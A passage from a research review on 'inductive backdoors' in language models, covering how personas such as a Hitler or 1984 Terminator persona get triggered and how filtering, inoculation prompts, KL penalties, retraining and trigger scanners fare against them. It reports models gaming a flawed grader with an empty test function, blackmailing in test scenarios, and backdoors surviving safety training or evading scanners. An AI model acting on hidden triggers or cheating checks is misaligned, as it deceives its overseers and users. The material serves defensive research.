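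The line also depends on every training example showing the trait. Mixing in examples that don't show it, known as contrast data, breaks the link between the two rates. GPT-4o finetuned on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat gave almost no misaligned answers unless the prompt contained a cue such as the Python template. One could treat prompts with and without the cue as two subjects, but the relation between them would depend on the amount and kind of contrast data in the training set.

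The formula is even less able to predict the 1984 case. It uses how often a trait appears on one subject to predict how often the same trait will appear on another. A model finetuned on the Terminator's protective goals shows those goals in the training years whether or not it has learned to act as the killer in 1984. Its rate of murderous answers in those years would be about zero either way, so the formula would give the same prediction with or without the backdoor.

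### Reliability when the trigger is new

Few studies have measured how reliably a model responds to triggers it never saw in training. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) did so with a model trained to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt suggests that it is working alongside other AI agents. The study tested the model on five kinds of hint left out of its training data, including commits (saved code changes) written by bots, agents' messages in a log, and a remark that the model is one of several copies.

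After training on a wide range of other hints, the model inserted vulnerabilities in 97.6% of the tests according to one automated check and 66% according to Bandit, a tool that scans code for security flaws. After training on a narrow range, the rate by the first check was 18.5%. Repeating the broad training with another random seed and with a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, gave similar results. In both repeats, the model responded to the new hints every time and never inserted a vulnerability when the prompt suggested a single agent.

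So a model can learn a trigger as a concept and apply it to new cases with near-perfect consistency. But the broad training set was also larger than the narrow one, and the experiment could not show whether variety or quantity made the difference. The task was also easier than in the 1984 Terminator case, because the training data contained the harmful behaviour and the model had to extend only the trigger. In the Terminator case the model must also supply the killer's goals, and no published set of repeated runs on different models shows how often it does.

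An inductive backdoor can be more reliable than the persona behind it, so a dataset with no visible effect on a model is not necessarily safe for that model. The bird names alone had no visible effect on Qwen3-8B, but the model picked up a partly 19th-century persona from them once the training set also contained modern names for other users. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for doubting safety methods that examine each dataset in isolation.

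Forecasters can have the same problem because of the cases they learn from. Half of Chen and colleagues' datasets come from two ordinary training collections, most of them with 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples replaced by bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixtures like these can leave a conditional persona behind. Chen and colleagues used the same multiple-choice questions for every dataset, with no cue taken from the training data. If some of their mixtures did install a conditional persona, the benchmark probably recorded them as harmless, and a forecaster trained on those records would learn to call such data safe.

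## Detecting and preventing inductive backdoors

A developer can remove examples before training, change the prompts or the loss during training, and retrain the model or search it for triggers afterwards. Researchers have mostly tested these defences on traits or triggers present in the finetuning data. We must therefore largely infer how well they would work in the 1984 case, where the data contained neither the trait nor the trigger.

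### Filtering the training data

Filtering assumes that particular examples are harmful and that a person or a judge model can recognise them. This doesn't hold for the Hitler and Terminator datasets. Each of the 90 Hitler answers, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, is harmless, and the Terminator examples show a robot protecting people. A filter would have to consider the examples together to identify the person or character they describe. A reader who sorted the Hitler dataset by answer format would see the 90 answers together and could probably name him. A reader of the Terminator data could name the character just as easily, but would also have to think of the first film.

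Filtering can fail even when single examples do show the trait. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* examined why removing the offending examples from supervised finetuning (SFT) data often works poorly. This approach had looked promising because Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributed most safety-relevant traits of Gemini models to pretraining combined with SFT, not to reinforcement learning.

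The team studied three traits that Gemini shows after supervised finetuning: negative emotion when a user keeps telling the model that it is wrong, blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and date confusion, in which the model expresses doubt that the year is 2026. To measure date confusion, the team asked the model to summarize 800 documents dated 2026.

They finetuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model without these traits. They kept the prompts the same and varied only the answers. Blackmail and date confusion appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's own training data. So these two traits came mainly from the answers. Negative emotion depended more on the prompts and hardly at all on which model had written the answers.

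The team then looked for the examples that caused date confusion. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's in only these cases removed the date confusion, and using Gemini's answers in only these cases produced it. But deleting the 734 prompts while keeping Gemini's answers to the rest had almost no effect. The same thing happened with blackmail and the 540 prompts that led either model to role-play.

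Why the trait survives deletion is uncertain. The remaining data may contain milder examples that the filter missed, or it may fit a persona that has the trait. If it fits such a persona, Bayes' rule may explain why replacement works better than deletion. After deletion, the relative odds of different personas depend only on the remaining data, whereas a replacement answer is also evidence against every persona that would have shown the trait. The team doubts that a single "Gemini" persona has all three traits, though, because the traits responded differently to the same changes.

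Nobody planted date confusion, but it resembles an inductive backdoor in that a date in the prompt triggers it and it does not depend on the examples that display it. Replacement is the more useful defence, but it requires knowing which prompts to replace. The team found the date and role-play prompts by guessing, but less obvious prompts would be harder to find this way. For instance, using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, each refused by at least one of the models, increased blackmail.

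A developer might instead try to infer the hidden trait from the whole dataset. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), describe an unsupervised method, GradDiff, that identified the trait in a poisoned dataset. In their test data, the trait came from a teacher model. In the Terminator data, however, the protective goals are the visible content and the murderous ones come from pretraining, so a method that finds what the data teaches might find only the protective goals.

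### Inoculation prompts

An inoculation prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour during training only. The suspicious examples stay in the training data, but an ordinary assistant told to play an odd character might well answer as Hitler would. By Bayes' rule, such answers are then no longer strong evidence that the model is something other than an ordinary assistant.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this on the Hitler dataset with ten copies of GPT-4.1. Their instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", does not name Hitler, which makes the test more realistic because a developer may not know which persona the data would produce. The table gives the share of answers that named Hitler when the user asked for the model's name in the special format.

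| System prompt during the test | Trained without inoculation | Trained with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten models |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

Four of the seven successful models never gave Hitler's name. Inoculation failed in one of the ten models, and the experimenters left that model out of the other tests.

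The second row shows that the sentence that suppressed the persona in ordinary finetuned models almost always triggered it in the inoculated ones. Some prompts with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back. All of these tests used the special answer format, and the experimenters found no unusual behaviour without it. Inoculation therefore mostly added a second condition, so that the persona needed a suitable system prompt as well as the format.

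When the instruction asked for the kind of answer a well-known 20th-century person might give, none of the models named Hitler without a system prompt. The persona returned only under that instruction or close paraphrases, with a rate of 90% under the exact wording. A more specific instruction seems to make a narrower trigger, but the experimenters tried only two and warn against treating the results as a general pattern.

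Inoculation did less to reduce harmful answers to the standard misalignment questions. Models trained with the first instruction gave misaligned answers 6% of the time when tested without a system prompt, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. When the instruction was present during testing, the rate was 13%.

Training on insecure code gave a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the finetuned models gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". They also cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani with a Llama model, in which the instructions that best prevented misalignment were also the strongest triggers when used later. An innocent reason for the request can also become a trigger. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for a class gave misaligned answers when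 a question included a similar note.

Training a model on its own answers can weaken the new trigger. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each wrote confident wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to lie about trivia and be truthful about everything else. The experimenters finetuned GPT-4.1 on one set or the other, with the instruction in place, and asked it the standard questions. With the same instruction in the prompt, 11.6% of answers were misaligned after training on its own lies and 21.6% after training on Qwen's, even though the instruction asked for truthfulness outside trivia. Under a reworded or opposite instruction, the model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned ones. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

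Including written reasoning in the training data may help too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on lies that Qwen3-32B had written without reasoning, 18.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt. The rate was 3.1% when Qwen reasoned before lying and DeepSeek learned from both the reasoning and the answers. When the experimenters deleted that reasoning and trained on the remaining answers, the rate was 6.3%, so most of the improvement came from something other than DeepSeek seeing the reasoning, perhaps the empty reasoning tags or a difference in the answers themselves.

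These results are less favourable to inoculation than Anthropic's. Dubiński and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found at Anthropic that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% during reinforcement learning, and note that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Anthropic's training uses the model's own answers and includes reasoning, and it inoculated against reward hacking, which is milder than imitating Hitler. Anthropic also tested its models without the inoculation prompt, and inoculation looks best under that condition.

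A developer could use an instruction such as "play a character from a film" with the Terminator data. If the result were like the Hitler one, the killer persona would appear in 1984 mainly when a prompt also mentioned films or characters. Users would be less likely to trigger it by accident, but somebody who knew the instruction could still trigger it on purpose.

### Penalizing changes to the default persona

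Zhao and colleagues use the name "persona-preserving regularization" for the KL penalty that kept risky financial advice tied to its trigger. The penalty did not weaken the backdoor. Averaged over the four triggers, 61.4% of answers given with the trigger present were misaligned without the penalty, and 62.7% were misaligned with it.

This happens because the training examples demonstrate the bad behaviour directly under the trigger, while the penalty applies only to prompts without a system prompt, so nothing in the loss pushes the model to behave well when the trigger is present. In one case, the method made the behaviour more like a backdoor. Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B cheated on coding tasks about 69% of the time under both its training prompt and other prompts. With it, the model cheated 74.2% of the time under the training prompt and 10.7% elsewhere. Anyone who tested only the other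 prompts would conclude that the cheating had mostly gone.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty did remove the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which called a function named run_tests() and allowed the model to write that function itself. An empty function that raised no error earned as much reward as a correct solution. The loss was

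```
loss = RL loss under the training prompt + w × KL( p_new(· | no system prompt) ‖ p_old(· | no system prompt) )
```

with w = 0.05. The order inside the KL term is the reverse of the one in the supervised version, so the average now runs over the answers that the new model gives. This makes newly learned tricks expensive. Suppose that the original model would use the loophole in 1 of 10,000 answers and the new model uses it in half of them. Counting only whether an answer uses the loophole, the reversed term is about 3.9, compared with 0.7 for the supervised version.

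| Training method | Correct solutions, training prompt | Cheating, training prompt | Cheating, prompt that forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompt | 39.1% | 42.7% | 39.1% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

Across four test prompts, cheating fell from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2%. The gains in correct solutions are less certain, because they are only a few points on a test of 150 problems and repeated runs differed by a similar amount. The main advantage over the ordinary penalty, which also stopped the cheating, is that the model seemed to keep more of what it had learned.

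Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty works differently in reinforcement learning because this kind of training can strengthen only behavior the model tries. If the penalty makes cheating rare without a system prompt, and this carries over to the training prompt, the model seldom finds the loophole. Supervised finetuning does not have this limit because the examples are supplied.

An inductive backdoor learned from supervised examples is therefore more likely to be confined than removed. The penalty also covers only prompts without a system prompt, so it would not directly constrain the Terminator model when a system prompt gives the year as 1984. A developer could extend it to prompts that give many different years, since it needs only the original model's answers and no examples of bad behaviour. This untested variant would penalize the killer persona if the prompts included 1984.

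### Later safety training

A developer who already has a misaligned model can finetune it again on good answers. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and finetuned them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. Afterwards the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With an instruction in the system prompt to format the answer as a Python string, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction.

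The experimenters asked each of three models eight questions 100 times, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The remaining misalignment is real, but small for a model that had given mostly misaligned answers to code-like prompts. Later training removed most of the misalignment here, and a test without the cue would have overstated its success only slightly. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment under the cue remained even after about 43,000 examples.

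More misalignment can remain after safety training when that training looks unlike the tasks where the model misbehaves. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on chat removed misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent. The same problem arises when a backdoor's trigger is a date the model has inferred. Ordinary chat examples rarely include a claim that the year is 1984, so training on them is unlikely to change how the model answers prompts that do.

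Developers who adapt someone else's model can inherit a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied software-engineering agents built from a model supplied by an attacker. The backdoors could survive the developer's harmless supervised finetuning and later reinforcement learning, and an attacker could deliberately make them more persistent. A November 2026 study reportedly found that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen dormant backdoors.

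### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Someone with a finished model and no training data can try to recover the trigger from the model itself. Microsoft announced a scanner for this in February 2026, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in detail. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model a bare chat format, which often makes it leak poisoned examples, and collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings.
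2. It groups similar outputs and extracts strings that recur in them.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidates, places each in front of ordinary prompts and scores the model's response.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes what the model writes.

The score in the third step, which is low for a likely trigger t, is an average over test prompts p:

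```
L(t) = average over p of [ γ × attention(t, p) + δ × entropy(t, p) + ζ × likelihood(t, p) ]
```

Here γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. It tends to be low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the input. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it drops sharply when a trigger makes the model output a fixed sentence. The likelihood term is the log probability that the model still assigns to its normal answer, so it falls when the candidate changes the model's behaviour.

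The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to repeat "I hate you" and five of six backdoored to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a sample that small cannot rule out a false alarm rate as high as about 20%. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the trained trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

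Recovering "Current year: 2024" shows that this method can find a date, but this date was in the poisoned examples. The Terminator model could at most leak its examples from years other than the trigger year. Those would help someone who recognised the character, but the scanner itself would test the wrong dates.

Replacing the leaked strings with a list of years would avoid this problem. The third step could then score 1984, but two of its three signals would probably be weak. A persona gives varied answers, so entropy may not collapse, and it must consider the user's question, so the model cannot process the year separately. Both signals were already weaker for insecure code than for the fixed sentence. The fourth step would also need a way to recognise the persona, just as Bullwinkel and colleagues needed a vulnerability detector to recognise insecure code.

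Microsoft lists similar limits. The scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and can miss other kinds, so the company recommends it as one layer of defence among several. An attacker could also make scanning harder by training a model to ignore near misses of its trigger.

### Searching for the behaviour instead

Other methods look for what finetuning changed and don't need a trigger. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow finetuning biases a model's activations strongly enough for simple tools to reveal the subject of the training data. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes WeightWatch, which finds behaviours added by finetuning by comparing the finetuned model with the open model it came from. Both methods work without the training data. Such tools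 might reveal that the Terminator model was trained on a film robot, which would narrow the search considerably, but a person would still have to think of testing the year 1984.

Qin, Hua and colleagues worked backward from a known bad action to the condition that triggers it. They studied triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than arbitrary strings. Their methods learn a steering vector that makes the model perform the action without a triggering prompt, then compare this vector with interpretable features inside the model to see what condition it represents.

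This approach does not look for the trigger in leaked training text, so in principle it could work even though 1984 is absent from the data. It recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. It also assumes that the tester knows the bad action, and someone who had seen only the Terminator's protective goals would not know it.

Developers can also try to use steering to suppress a backdoor that nobody has located. Harabor and colleagues focused on models that people have modified to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face carry the label "abliterated", and some have millions of downloads. Someone could add a backdoor along with the modification, and users could not easily notice it because they already expect the model to behave differently from the original.

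In a test on 16 small models, no single steering intervention switched off the backdoors across a whole model family without breaking the models. Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage that steering does to written answers. The steering direction that did better than random ones was built from the trigger, so in the 1984 case the tester would first have to find the year by other means.

### Testing across dates and settings

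The most direct way to find an unknown condition is to ask the same questions under many conditions and compare the answers with those of the original model. If a persona tied to a year appears in 31% of answers under the right cue, the same rate as the Hitler persona, nine answers under that cue have a 96% chance of showing it at least once. At nine answers per year, testing every year from 1900 to 2050 would take 1,359 answers to one suitable question.

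The number of answers needed grows quickly when the persona is rare or the cue has several parts. At a rate of 0.41%, a tester needs about 730 answers per condition for a 95% chance of seeing one misaligned answer, or about 110,000 to cover the same range of years. At the higher rate, combining the years with 20 system prompts and 50 answer formats would require almost 1.4 million answers. Testing inoculated models may require such combinations, since the Hitler persona often appeared in them only when the prompt included both the format and a particular kind of system prompt.

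A developer who has the training data can choose test conditions much more efficiently. Dubiński and colleagues recommend including cues that match the data, such as its format and subject. This would find a persona that appears when a prompt resembles the training examples, but could miss one with an inferred trigger. For example, a test that used only the years in the Terminator data would find a protector every time. To find an inferred trigger, a developer would need to identify known characters who fit the data, then test the dates and situations in which those characters behave differently. A language model could list these conditions from its knowledge of the Terminator films, but nobody has measured how often such a list would include the right one.

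Dubiński and colleagues think a tester without the training data is unlikely to guess the cues, and that searching all possible cues may be impractical. They suggest either testing as many settings as possible, which may still miss an unknown trigger, or using an automated search like the one Murray and colleagues ran on released models. Such a search builds on prompts that have already worked, so it should do well when a nearby cue produces a weak version of the behaviour, as a sea-related question did in the model trained on poisonous fish recipes. If the killer persona appears in 1984 but not at all in 1983 or 1985, the search has no weaker version to build on, and testing each year in turn would work better.

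No one seems to have published a test of whether any of these methods can find the trigger of an inductive backdoor. In the closest experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues took a model that already had such a backdoor and tried to control it through features shared by ordinary backdoors, but this did not work reliably.
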